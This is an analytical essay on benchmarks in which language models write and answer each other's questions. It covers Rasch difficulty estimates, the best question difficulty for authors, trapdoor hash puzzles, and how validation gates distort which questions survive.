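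The noise can be considerable, though. An attempt reveals most about a question's difficulty when the solver has an even chance of answering correctly. If the chance of success is *p*, the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so an attempt with a 97% chance of success yields only about a ninth as much information as one with a 50% chance. Marro and colleagues' pool has a wide gap between strong and weak solvers. By GPT-5.4's count, the four strongest models answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly, and the other four between 16% and 45%. When all the strong solvers succeed on a question and all the weak ones fail, the results don't show whether it is only just beyond the weak models or nearly too hard for the strong ones. Its rating then depends largely on the priors and the author's other questions.

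A bad fit causes a different problem, which more data from the same pool won't solve. Suppose some models solve a geometry question 80% of the time and a combinatorics question 50% of the time, while other models do the reverse. The combinatorics question comes out 1.39 logits harder than the geometry question in a pool of geometry specialists, 1.39 logits easier in a pool of combinatorics specialists, and equally hard in an even mixture.

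Questions can also differ in how sharply they separate weak solvers from strong ones, and then no single number describes how much harder one question is than another for all solvers. Suppose a solver of strength *s* has log odds *s* of answering one question correctly and 2*s* of answering another. The second question is one logit easier than the first for solvers of strength 1 and one logit harder for solvers of strength −1.

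In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) take more precautions against such problems. They estimate question difficulty for 25 existing benchmarks and argue that a failure rate means little unless we know how capable the failing models are. For ordinary questions, as opposed to long computer tasks, they chose 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, spread across a public ranking with a few extra at each end. Each model attempted each question up to 32 times, for a total of up to 384 attempts per question.

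They also compared the Rasch formula with richer statistical models, including one that gives each question its own steepness and one that allows for several kinds of ability. When they left out one solver at a time, the difficulties changed so little that they consider 12 solvers enough. That is good evidence that the difficulties don't depend heavily on any single solver, but weaker evidence about the effect of replacing half the pool. The test also didn't cover benchmarks whose writers compete against the solvers.

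Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and MathDuels both calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the existing questions at random and refitting the ratings, always with the same models. The intervals therefore don't cover changes in the pool of models.

To test their fit, Marro and colleagues estimate the strengths from four fifths of the questions and predict the outcomes on the rest. The fit has no residual for a held-out question, so the predictions use only the author's and solver's strengths. The predictions are right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver succeeds.

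That baseline is easy to beat in a pool with such a wide gap. Predicting that the four strong models succeed and the four weak ones fail would be right about 82% of the time, going by GPT-5.4's count of correct answers. The fit more than halves the remaining errors, so author and solver strengths capture something beyond the split between strong and weak models. But the test covers only these eight solvers, and different questions might be hard for another model.

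## How hard a question does it pay an author to ask?

An author does well when other models fail its questions, which favors hard ones. But it also has to supply a correct answer, and it's more likely to get a hard question wrong. The best difficulty depends on how the author's ability compares with its opponents' and on the penalty for a rejected question.

### The best difficulty in a simple model

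None of the papers on the three systems works out the author's best choice, but the Rasch formula gives one under simple assumptions. Let *A* be the author's ability, *B* the opponent's and *d* the question's difficulty, all in logits. Suppose that each side attempts the question once and that, at a given difficulty, their successes are independent. The author wins if its own answer is right and the opponent fails:

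P(author wins) = σ(*A* − *d*) × σ(*d* − *B*)

As *d* rises, the author's chance of being right falls at a relative rate equal to its chance of being wrong, and the opponent's chance of being wrong rises at a relative rate equal to its chance of being right. The product of the two chances peaks where these rates are equal, at *d* = (*A* + *B*)/2, halfway between the two abilities. The author's chance of winning is then σ((*A* − *B*)/2)², which is 25% for an author as strong as its opponent, 53% for one 2 logits stronger and 7% for one 2 logits weaker.

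The Token Games adds a penalty, because an invalid puzzle gives the opponent a point. The author's expected gain per puzzle is its chance of winning a point minus its chance of giving one away:

Expected gain = σ(*A* − *d*) × σ(*d* − *B*) − σ(*d* − *A*)

If the two sides are equally strong, σ(*d* − *B*) equals σ(*d* − *A*), so the author is always more likely to concede a point than to win one. Its best choice is a question so easy that both sides are sure to answer correctly, which leaves the score unchanged. The same is true of a weaker author.

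A stronger author can make a net gain, but it should ask easier questions than it would without the penalty. With a lead of 2 logits, it should aim about 1.7 logits below its own ability instead of 1.0. Its chance of winning falls only from 53% to 49%, while its chance of writing an invalid puzzle falls from 27% to 16%.

| Author's lead over opponent | Best difficulty without a penalty | Chance of winning | Best difficulty with the penalty | Expected gain in points |
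|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 logits | 1.0 above own ability | 7% | Trivial | 0 |
| 0 | Equal to own ability | 25% | Trivial | 0 |
| 1 logit | 0.5 below | 39% | 1.6 below | 0.13 |
| 2 logits | 1.0 below | 53% | 1.7 below | 0.33 |

In these figures, every point has the same value. But in a duel, an author that is one point behind with only its own puzzle left gains nothing from a safe draw, so it should go back to the halfway point.

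### When a rejected question costs nothing

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking gives an author five attempts to fill each slot, with no penalty for a rejected question beyond the lost attempt. Suppose that an author is exactly as strong as a solver, that the gate makes no mistakes and that the author aims at the same difficulty every time. The author then defeats the solver in the most slots by aiming about 0.8 logits above its own ability. Each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, but five attempts fill 83% of the slots, and the solver fails 70% of the admitted questions. The author therefore wins in 58% of its slots, compared with at most 25% if it had one attempt.

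The rating rewards even more ambition than that. Author strength depends only on admitted questions, so an empty slot doesn't count against the author.

MathDuels has no retries, but its cap on credit similarly avoids penalizing an author for writing a problem too hard for it to answer. A problem the author answers wrongly counts for no more than the average of those it answers correctly. A problem harder than that average therefore raises the author's rating if the author answers it correctly and leaves the rating unchanged otherwise. An easy problem lowers the rating even if the author answers it correctly.

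The models may not respond to any of these incentives, because the prompts barely mention them. Henniger and Poesia tell authors to make each puzzle "as hard as they can" and warn them of a penalty for a wrong solution, but don't give its size. A model that follows this instruction literally will make its puzzles harder than is best for its score. In their published question prompt, Marro and colleagues ask for a challenging but solvable problem and don't explain the rating. When they left out the warning that they would check the author's solution first, the ranking of solvers stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.89, but they don't report whether the questions became harder.

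### What the authors did

The Token Games has the clearest data, since it records the result of every puzzle, including the invalid ones. The authors differed enormously:

| Author | Opponent failed | Opponent solved it | Invalid | Net points per 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 33.5% | 6.2% | +54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 52.1% | 9.7% | +29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | 84.3% | 2.4% | +11 |
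| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 95.0% | 3.2% | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 36.6% | 51.8% | −40 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 9.5% | 24.1% | 66.4% | −57 |
| All 18 models | 16.3% | 55.6% | 28.2% | −12 |

Ten of the 18 models gave away more points as authors than they won, and would have done better by asking for a number equal to 2 in every round. Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles came close to this strategy. The model finished eleventh in the ranking despite solving only 69.5% of its opponents' valid puzzles, while GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 89.3% and finished fourteenth.

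Henniger and Poesia conclude that writing good puzzles is substantially harder for models than solving them, citing GPT-5.5, which won 38.2% of its rounds as an author but solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it received. These percentages aren't comparable, because a solver only has to be right, while an author also needs its opponent to fail. In the simple model, even a puzzle of ideal difficulty wins only a quarter of the time against an equal opponent. The large number of invalid puzzles is better evidence that writing puzzles is hard for models.

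The authors could see the earlier rounds of the duel and adjust. Their puzzles became harder. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles in the first round and 490 in the fourteenth. Henniger and Poesia also gave all the valid puzzles to three solvers outside the duels. The success rate fell by 0.81 percentage points per round for the weakest solver, Grok 4 Fast, and by 0.33 for the strongest, GPT-5.4 Nano.

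The authors gained almost nothing from the extra difficulty. They defeated 117 opponents in the first round and 174 in the last, but their invalid puzzles, which they couldn't answer themselves, also rose from 207 to 254. Together they lost a net 90 points in the first round and 80 in the last, and they lost more than 90 in almost every round between. Most of the change came early, with opponents solving fewer puzzles in the sixth round (480) than in the fourteenth.

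### Overconfidence and careless mistakes

The simple model assumes that an author estimates its own ability correctly. If an author is only as strong as its opponent but overestimates its ability by 2 logits, and picks the difficulty that would be best under the penalty if that estimate were right, it will win 24% of its rounds. Its own answer will be wrong in 58% of its rounds, and it will lose an average of a third of a point per puzzle.

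Critique-Resilient Benchmarking provides direct evidence of such misjudgments. In 80 of the 81 slots that stayed empty, the author's last question passed its own check, but other models then rejected it. In the remaining slot, the author never wrote a question that passed its own check. GPT-3.5 accounts for 35 of the 80 slots and Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, for 29.

Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the invalid puzzles in The Token Games, however. If Gemini 3 Flash had just asked questions that were too hard for it, they should also have been hard for its opponents, but the opponents solved three quarters of its valid puzzles. A mixture of very easy and impossibly hard puzzles could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary carelessness. Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut the share of invalid puzzles from 66.4% to 9.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 17.5% to 4.9% for Claude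 Opus 4.7.

In some of the published puzzles, the author used the right mathematics but made a mistake in carrying it out. One puzzle by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a version of a challenge that Fermat set in 1657, required whole numbers *u* and *v* with *u*² − 61*v*² = 1. It also required *v* to be greater than 10¹⁷, which rules out the famous smallest solution. The next solution follows from the smallest by a standard formula, but the author got a long multiplication wrong. Its value for *v* starts with the correct six digits, 798,920, but most of the later digits are wrong.

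Claude Opus 4.8 avoided this problem. It wrote a puzzle about large numbers that are both square and triangular (1 + 2 + 3 + … + *n* for some *n*), which leads to the same kind of equation. It submitted a short Python expression as its solution instead of a number, so the system did the arithmetic when it checked the answer. The puzzle was valid, but GPT-5.4 solved it.

These cases show a second weakness of the simple model, which uses a single number *A* for everything an author does. GPT-5.5 at low effort solved other models' puzzles better than 13 of its competitors did, but got most of its own answers wrong. Answering one's own question correctly is evidently a different task from answering someone else's.

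### Starting from the answer

An author can also make its own task much easier by choosing the answer first. For example, it can multiply the primes 7,907 and 7,919 and ask for the factors of 62,615,533. The opponent then has to search for factors the author already knows. GPT-5.4 did this on a much larger scale in its puzzle with a 39-digit prime factor.

In the simple model, working backwards gives the author a head start of *k* logits on that one question. The author's chance of being right becomes σ(*A* + *k* − *d*), and *A* + *k* replaces *A* in the earlier results. The author should therefore ask harder questions as its head start grows. With a head start of 4 logits, an author no stronger than its opponent should no longer ask trivial questions but ones about 1.5 logits above both their abilities, even with the penalty. It would then win 76% of its rounds.

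Cryptography provides the extreme case. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. A computer can calculate the code almost instantly, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it except by guessing. Suppose an author picks 20 random lowercase letters, publishes their hash and asks for the letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so at a trillion guesses per second the search would take about 300 million years on average.

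Asking a solver to recover a long random string from its hash is a trapdoor question, one that is easy to build from a known answer but infeasible to solve without it. The question is well posed, and anyone can check the author's answer by computing one hash. Even a weak author would beat a strong opponent almost every time. But the question would be useless for comparing solvers, because the best and worst would both fail it.

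Building a hash puzzle isn't so easy for a language model, because it must calculate the hash correctly. The models writing puzzles in The Token Games apparently had to do such calculations without running code. DeepSeek V3.2 made a mistake even in the much simpler calculation for its fifth-power puzzle. Submitting a Python expression as the solution doesn't help, since the hash itself has to appear in the published puzzle.

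An author can instead use a text and hash that it remembers from somewhere, but its opponent may remember them too. GPT-5.5 based one puzzle on the first block of the Bitcoin ledger and asked for the number that gives the block its known hash. Trying every candidate would take up to 4.3 billion attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the number, 2,083,236,893. In another puzzle, GPT-5.5 hid a 24-letter password in the prime factors of a huge number and checked it against a published test case for a hashing procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the test case and reconstructed the number. In both rounds the author and solver succeeded because they had memorised the same thing, so their successes weren't independent, although the simple model assumes they are.

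GPT-5.5 was also unlucky with a puzzle about an elliptic curve, a structure widely used in encryption. Given two points on the curve, the solver had to find which multiple of the first equals the second. Finding it is infeasible in general, but an author can choose the multiple first and then compute the second point. GPT-5.5's construction was sound, but it lost the round because it got one of the 64 digits of a standard constant wrong when writing it from memory.

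The strongest authors often used cryptographic ideas. When Henniger and Poesia had GPT-5.4 Nano label the puzzles by topic, it labelled 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles as hashing and 50.7% of GPT-5.5's as cryptography. The three outside solvers solved 72% of valid puzzles overall, but only 45% of all cryptography puzzles and 36% of those that used HMAC, a method that combines a hash with a secret key. They solved more than 90% of puzzles about perfect squares or the digits of a number.

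Most of these puzzles can't have been true trapdoors, because the solvers would then have scored close to zero. The average puzzle has between five and six labels, so a hash may be only one step in it. Topic doesn't explain the strongest authors' success either, since the outside solvers got only 34% of GPT-5.5's valid puzzles right, a lower rate than for cryptography puzzles in general.

MathDuels offers some evidence about what happens when authors can run code, which would let them calculate a hash. Xu and colleagues let their four strongest authors do so, and the solvers, which could also run code, failed 21.8% of the time instead of 21.1%. They conclude that tools can't inflate a problem's difficulty, but the experiment shows only that these authors didn't use their tools that way under those prompts. An author with a computer could easily multiply two 300-digit primes, give the product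 and ask for the smaller prime, which no solver would have a realistic chance of finding.

### Solving one's own puzzles without notes

An author model that started from the answer may be unable to solve its own puzzle later. When Henniger and Poesia gave the author models their own valid puzzles again without notes, the models solved 90.0% of them.

The combined figure of 95% overstates how many of the hard puzzles were solved, because it includes the opponents' solutions, and opponents had already solved most of the valid puzzles. Subtracting those solutions from the combined total shows that, of the 2,090 puzzles an opponent failed to solve, the author solved 1,611, or about 77%. The rate was 93% for GPT-5.5, 77% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Claude Opus 4.8.

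In most cases where an opponent failed, the author didn't need its notes, so the puzzle probably wasn't a trapdoor. This isn't certain, because a second run of the same model has the same memory and habits. If the author chose a supposedly random password the first time, the second run might guess it.

Neither model solved the remaining puzzles, roughly 5% of the valid ones. Henniger and Poesia link these to the strongest authors, and about half do come from the four authors that won most often, including 99 from GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, the second most successful author, contributed only 19, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini contributed 55.

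A model can also fail a puzzle that isn't especially hard. DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 77% of its own valid puzzles on the second attempt, although its opponents had solved 85% of them. Some of the 5% are probably puzzles that both models happened to get wrong. Others may be very hard but solvable by reasoning, and a few may be trapdoors. Giving the authors several more attempts without notes would identify many of the unlucky failures. To separate the very hard puzzles from the trapdoors, someone would have to read the code and work out whether any method is faster than guessing.

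## What does the gate do to the distribution of difficulty?

Models choose how hard to make the questions they write, but only questions that pass the gate count towards the ratings. If hard questions pass less often than easy ones, the benchmark will be easier than the full set of questions the models proposed. The models whose questions fail most often will then also be rated on the least representative samples of their work.

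### From proposed to admitted questions

Take all the sound questions that an author proposes, and let *f*(*d*) be their density at difficulty *d*. (A question with no correct answer has no difficulty, so it doesn't count here.) If a question of difficulty *d* passes with probability π(*d*), the density among admitted questions is

*g*(*d*) = *f*(*d*) × π(*d*) / *P*

Here *P* is the overall pass rate, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. The average difficulty changes by

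admitted average − proposed average = Cov(*d*, π(*d*)) / *P*

The covariance is negative if harder questions pass less often, and zero if passing does not depend on difficulty. A gate that threw out half the questions at random would not change the distribution of difficulty.

Real gates aren't random in this way. An author is more likely to get a hard question wrong. A hard question also tends to need a longer solution, which gives critics more steps to attack as wrong or unexplained. But mistakes in hard solutions are harder to find, so some hard questions survive only because critics missed the author's error.

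The Token Games provides some evidence of the pattern. When models retried their own valid puzzles without notes, they solved about 94% of those an opponent had solved and 77% of those an opponent had failed to solve, which is a real but not steep decline.

A second filter reduces the share of easy questions that affect the ranking. A question that every solver gets right doesn't help rank the solvers, so the ranking depends on questions that at least one of them gets wrong, even if nobody formally removes the others. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one solver gets a question wrong is 1 minus the product of all the solvers' chances of success. This chance rises with the question's difficulty and with the number of solvers.

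### An example with three levels

Suppose an author proposes equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and answers 95%, 60% and 10% of them correctly. Critics catch 95% of its wrong answers, so a medium question passes with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.62. Suppose also that 18 equally strong solvers attempt each admitted question and answer correctly 99%, 90% and 50% of the time at the three levels.

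| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed questions | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of passing | 95% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Share of admitted questions | 55% | 36% | 8% |
| Chance that an admitted question defeats at least one solver | 17% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Share of admitted questions that defeat someone | 19% | 64% | 17% |

The gate cuts the share of hard questions from a third to a twelfth. The second filter then removes most of the easy ones, and nearly two thirds of the remaining questions are of medium difficulty.

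The gate also changes how authors compare. If the three levels are placed at −2, 0 and 2 logits, the proposed questions average 0, but this author's admitted questions average −0.94. If a stronger author proposed the same mix but answered 99%, 95% and 80% correctly, its admitted questions would average −0.13. Although both authors proposed the same difficulties, their ratings would differ by about 0.8 logits, or 140 Elo points.

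Whether this gap is an error depends on what the rating is for. Marro and colleagues define author strength as conditional on passing the gate, so the gap is correct under their definition. It would be a mistake, though, to read it as a difference in how difficult the authors try to make their questions.

The gate can also distort solvers' average scores. Sun and colleagues treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions over a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They measure its mismatch with an intended distribution by the average distance questions would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. They prove that if the gap between two models' success rates changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, the mismatch can distort the gap between their average scores by at most *L* times that distance.

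If the three levels are set at 0, 0.5 and 1, the gate in the example moves the distribution by 0.24. For comparison, ten of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and the furthest was 0.18 away. Suppose two solvers tie on easy questions, but one leads by 5 percentage points on medium questions and 30 on hard ones. That solver would lead by 11.7 points on the proposed questions but only 4.3 on the admitted ones.

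The Rasch formula largely avoids this problem because it doesn't compare average scores. If the formula fits the data, a shortage of hard questions leaves the estimated gap between two solvers roughly right but less precise. The loss of precision is greatest for the strongest solvers, which rarely fail easier questions.

### When any critic can veto

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking eliminates a question if an objection from any of seven critics is upheld. Suppose each critic independently causes 2% of sound questions to be wrongly rejected. The chance that a sound question survives all seven is then 0.98⁷ ≈ 87%, so the gate would reject 13% of sound questions. With 18 equally reliable critics, it would reject 30%.

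The 2% must include the judges' mistakes, because a false objection eliminates a question only if the judges uphold it. Assuming that the critics err independently is pessimistic, since the gate would reject only 2% of sound questions if all seven made the same mistakes.

False rejections would cancel out of the selection formula if their rate were the same at every difficulty. But long solutions give critics more places to raise a mistaken objection, so the rate may be higher for hard questions. If each critic wrongly rejects 1% of sound easy questions and 10% of sound hard ones, the gate as a whole rejects 7% of the sound easy questions and 52% of the sound hard ones.

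### Which authors got their questions through

Marro and colleagues report how many of the benchmark's 44 topics each model filled within five attempts when writing questions. If we assume that each of a model's attempts had the same chance of passing, we can estimate that chance.

| Author | Topics filled | Implied chance per attempt | Solver results behind its author strength |
|---|---|---|---|
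| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 each | Probably above 56% | 308 each |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 31% | 259 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27% | 245 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 8% | 105 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 4% | 56 |

The four frontier models filled all their slots, but with five tries per slot they would have filled about 99% of them even if the gate had rejected 40% of their attempts. So we can't tell from this how many of their harder questions the gate rejected.

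For weak authors, the main problem is which topics remain after the gate. GPT-3.5's author strength is based on the eight topics where it wrote a question and a solution that survived review by seven critics. These are probably topics where it is unusually strong, or where it happened to write a simple question. One of its sample questions asks for the radical of the ideal generated by *x*² − 4, a standard algebra exercise. The ideal is its own radical because *x*² − 4 = (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2) has no repeated factor. A sample question by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale has three parts and requires a proof that a map between projective planes has an inverse.

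The author models therefore aren't being compared on the same topics. Marro and colleagues could refit the ratings using only the topics that every author model filled, but there are at most eight. Comparing the four frontier models with each other avoids missing topics, but not the effects of retries.

### Questions missing for a reason

Statisticians call data missing at random if, given everything observed, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. This condition would hold if a server failure deleted 81 questions at random. The gate in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking violates it, because a question's difficulty affects whether it passes, and a question that fails has no solver results from which to estimate its difficulty.

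The empty slots don't necessarily bias the ratings of the questions that passed, since solvers attempted those as usual. But conclusions about an author's questions in general, including those that failed the gate, could be wrong. The fit assumes that each author's admitted questions form a bell curve around the author's strength, which is a poor description if the gate has removed most of one side.

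Exam designers face a similar problem when candidates can choose which questions to answer. Two students may get the same mark on essays of very different difficulty. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, ask whether the choices on real exams have been equally difficult, and what assumptions would let examiners adjust the marks if they weren't. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, explain that fairness requires such an adjustment. But the adjustment depends on how candidates would have done on the questions they avoided.

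Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, give conditions under which the usual models, including the Rasch model, remain valid for exams that let candidates choose their questions. Except in extraordinary circumstances, a candidate's choice must give no information about how they would have done on the skipped questions beyond what we can infer from their recorded answers. A student who avoids a geometry question because she knows she can't do it violates this condition.

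The reason data are missing therefore matters. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, consider choice alongside omitted answers, time limits and adaptive tests, in which a computer picks each question using the candidate's earlier answers. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* distinguishes selection based on test performance from selection based on independently collected information, such as a candidate's level of education, because the two require different analyses.

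The gates don't fit neatly into the second category. In MathDuels, the verifier examines a problem only after a solver has disagreed with the author, so selection depends directly on performance. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, critics attack a question before anyone solves it, but the same seven models later serve as solvers. A model that can refute the author's wrong answer probably has a better than usual chance of answering the question correctly.

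When one student avoids an essay question, other students usually answer it, but no solver attempts a question that fails the gate in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking or The Token Games. Benchmark designers can therefore be worse off than examiners, though they have the advantage that they can give the rejected questions to the same models later.

The empty slots also carry information about proficiency, which the fit ignores. *Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) argues that knowing which questions candidates chose could measure their proficiency about as reliably as marking their answers. Similarly, ranking the models by pass count puts the four weaker ones in almost the same order as GPT-5.4's count of their correct answers, with only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick changing places, and puts all four frontier models ahead of them.

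### What authors do after a rejection

Retries can restore the share of hard questions or reduce it further. In the three-level example, suppose the author has up to five attempts to fill each slot and again starts with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions.

| What the author does after a rejection | Easy | Medium | Hard | Slots filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 55% | 36% | 8% | 57% |
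| Picks a new level at random | 55% | 36% | 8% | 99% |
| Tries again at the same level | 39% | 39% | 21% | 85% |
| Drops to the next easier level | 57% | 38% | 5% | Nearly 100% |

Persisting after a rejection keeps many more hard questions but leaves slots empty, while retreating fills the slots with easier questions. The contrast is larger if the author always starts with a hard question. It would fill only 54% of its slots if it persisted, all with hard questions averaging 2 logits. Retreating would fill almost every slot but lower the average to −0.4 logits. The same model could have two very different author strengths, depending only on how it reacts to rejection.

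Critique-Resilient Benchmarking includes an author model's earlier attempts in the prompt for a new one, so the model could respond by writing an easier question. Marro and colleagues don't report whether later questions were easier. They could check this for admitted questions without a new experiment by comparing, for each author model, the difficulty of questions that passed on the first attempt with the difficulty of those that passed on a later one.

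### Sound problems that their authors can't solve

Some of the hard questions that a gate rejects would have been good ones. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write problems for programming contests. The model takes an existing problem from Codeforces, a website for such contests, and changes some of its conditions. It then writes a fast solution and a slow one that tries all the possibilities. The system accepts the problem only if the two solutions agree on every test case that the slow one can finish in time.

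About 4.2% of the problems could be solved by people or other models but not by the model that wrote them. The acceptance test filters these out because the writing model's fast solution is wrong, and so does any gate that requires that model to answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues would like to recover such problems, but finding them currently takes a lot of expert labour.

The model solved about another 5% of the problems between 10% and 50% of the time. Whether a problem like this passes depends largely on luck, since the author usually gets only one chance to supply the answer.

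The published example of a problem its author couldn't solve shows why recovery isn't simple. Two restaurant chains, red and blue, want to open as many restaurants as possible in a town whose junctions form a branching network. Neighbouring junctions can't have different chains, and junctions two steps apart can't have the same one. The problem statement includes an example with five junctions in a line and gives the maximum as three restaurants. But putting red at the first two junctions and blue at the last two obeys both rules, for a total of four. The rules are clear, so the problem has a correct solution, but someone would have to correct the example before using the problem in a benchmark.

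The system also seems to reject many problems that their authors solved. Zhou and colleagues say that it filters out 27% of problems and raises the share with correct solutions from 86% to 94%. If the 27% refers to all problems, then of every 100, the system keeps 73, about 69 of them with correct solutions. It therefore rejects roughly 17 problems with correct solutions to remove 10 with wrong ones. That may be acceptable for training data, where more problems are easy to generate, but it is a large loss for a benchmark if the rejected problems are mostly hard.

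An author's failure doesn't prove that a problem is hard, though. In MathDuels, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a problem about how large the running integral of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 can be, relative to the function itself, if the function averages zero. Its own answer was wrong, but 15 of 17 solvers found the correct one, 1/π. MathDuels corrected the answer and kept this fairly easy problem. Because it keeps problems that their authors answered incorrectly, it should lose far fewer hard problems.

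### The questions that everyone solves

Even so, MathDuels has many easy problems. For about 218 of the 559 valid problems (39%), every solver got the right answer. The gate had almost no effect on this share, because it removed only 11 problems. Including them would have lowered the share to 38%.

The problems vary widely in difficulty. In the easiest subject area, the average success rate was 92.2%. If every problem had been that easy, and solvers' mistakes were independent, all 18 solvers would have succeeded on at most 23% of the problems. They all succeeded on 39%, so the mistakes must be concentrated on a smaller group of difficult problems.

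These 218 problems don't help rank the solvers, so the exam's effective size is closer to 341 problems. It could shrink further as the weakest models drop out of the pool.

### Why the hardest questions look easier the second time

Even without a gate, selecting the hardest questions by their results exaggerates their difficulty. Suppose that 271 questions were all equally hard, and that each of seven solvers had a 20% chance of failing any of them. By luck alone, about nine questions would have four or more failures. If the same solvers tried those nine again, only 1.4 of the seven would fail each question on average.

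Test designers call this capitalization on chance, and the fall on the second attempt is regression to the mean. If both true difficulties and measurement errors follow bell curves, the expected result of a retest is

average + *r* × (measured difficulty − average), with *r* = τ² / (τ² + ε²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true difficulties and ε is the standard error of a single measurement. Seven attempts at even odds give a standard error of about 0.76 logits. If τ is 1 logit, *r* is 0.64, and a question measured at 2 logits above average should come out about 1.3 above average on a retest. With 18 attempts, the expected retest value is 1.6. In real pools, retest values fall closer to the average because many attempts aren't near even odds and so give less information about difficulty.

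Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average in advance, as the priors in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking do. If those priors match the real spread of difficulties, the top-rated questions shouldn't look easier on average when tested again. But the residual width of 1 logit was chosen arbitrarily, so the correction could be too strong or too weak.

The penalty in MathDuels is also a form of shrinkage. A penalty of λ*d*² is equivalent to a normal prior with a standard deviation of √(1/(2λ)). With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 7 logits, which is too wide to correct much except the ratings of problems that everyone solved or everyone failed. With λ = 0.1, it is about 2.2 logits, which would correct the noisier ratings noticeably.

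Luck also affects claims about problems that at least one strong model fails to solve. In MathDuels, 27.6% of newcomers' problems and 8.0% of other problems went unsolved by at least one previous leader. Three solvers that each slipped on a random 2.7% of problems would produce the 8.0%. Each would have to slip on about 10% of the newcomers' problems to produce the 27.6%, which is hard to explain by random slips alone. Repeating the failed attempts would show how many of the failures persist.

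### Correcting for the gate

The most direct remedy is to publish the rejected questions with the reason for each rejection, and then have solvers attempt the sound ones. Culpepper and Balamuta propose a similar approach for exams, called "answer two, choose one". Candidates answer both questions before choosing between them, so no answers are missing. In a benchmark, solvers could attempt every question while the gate decides only which ones count toward the score.

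This requires finding out which rejected questions are sound and what their answers are. It would be easiest in The Token Games, where code can check any proposed solution. Solvers could attempt all 3,621 rejected puzzles, and a single success would prove that a puzzle has a solution. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, experts could examine a random sample of the rejected questions, but their judgment would be least reliable on the hardest ones.

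Another option is to model difficulty and passing together. Culpepper and Balamuta do this for exam candidates' answers and choices. Heckman-type selection models, named after the economist James Heckman, are a common version. In the simplest one, each question has a difficulty and an unobserved passing score, both bell-shaped, and it passes if the score is above a threshold. If the proposed questions have average difficulty α and standard deviation τ, the admitted ones have an average of

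α + ρτ × φ(*c*) / Φ(*c*)

Here ρ is the correlation between difficulty and passing score, Φ(*c*) is the pass rate and φ(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *c*. If we assume that each slot is one proposed question, τ is 1 logit and ρ is −0.5, GPT-3.5's admitted questions would be 0.73 logits easier on average than the ones it proposed, and GPT-4o's would be 0.14 logits easier. If ρ is −0.8, the differences would be 1.16 and 0.23.

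The correction depends on ρ, which can be estimated from the admitted questions only by assuming a bell-shaped distribution. A more reliable estimate requires something that changes a question's chance of passing without changing its difficulty. For example, researchers could randomly assign two critics to some questions and seven to others.

Weighting does not require a bell curve. Each admitted question counts in proportion to 1 divided by its chance of passing, so a hard question in the three-level example gets a weight of 6.9 and an easy one 1.05. This restores the equal thirds on average, but it assumes that we know the chances of passing and that none is zero. If an author never answers a certain kind of question correctly, there are no admitted examples to weight. Large weights also make the result noisy, because a few hard questions represent many missing ones.

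The Token Games results allow a crude version of the weighting, using the puzzle authors' success on their second attempts as the chance of passing. Opponents failed to solve about 23% of valid puzzles, and weighting raises this to 26%. By this measure, the gate distorted the distribution only slightly. However, the calculation leaves out any sound puzzles that their authors could never have answered, and the second attempts are an imperfect substitute for the original check because they were made without notes.

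Without these assumptions, one can still calculate bounds on the average failure rate. For each topic that GPT-3.5 left empty, solvers might have failed a sound question anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so their average failure rate across all 44 topics could fall anywhere in a range 82 percentage points wide. The range is 66 points wide for Phi-4, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick and 16 for GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, the admitted questions alone therefore reveal very little about how hard these models' questions would have been on a full set of topics.

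Whatever the relation between difficulty and passing, a gate can't shift average difficulty by more than the standard deviation of the proposed difficulties multiplied by the square root of the ratio of rejected to admitted questions. This limit is 0.63 standard deviations for The Token Games and 0.14 for MathDuels. It is lower if any of the rejected questions were unsound.

None of these calculations puts hard questions back into the benchmark. Sun and colleagues' BenchFill method does this by filling gaps in the difficulty scale. An improvement confined to one of these gaps can go undetected, no matter how often the models repeat the test. BenchFill has a language model rewrite existing questions, estimates the difficulty of each new version from other models' attempts, and keeps the version closest to the middle of the gap. With three new questions per benchmark, it reduced the combined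 width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

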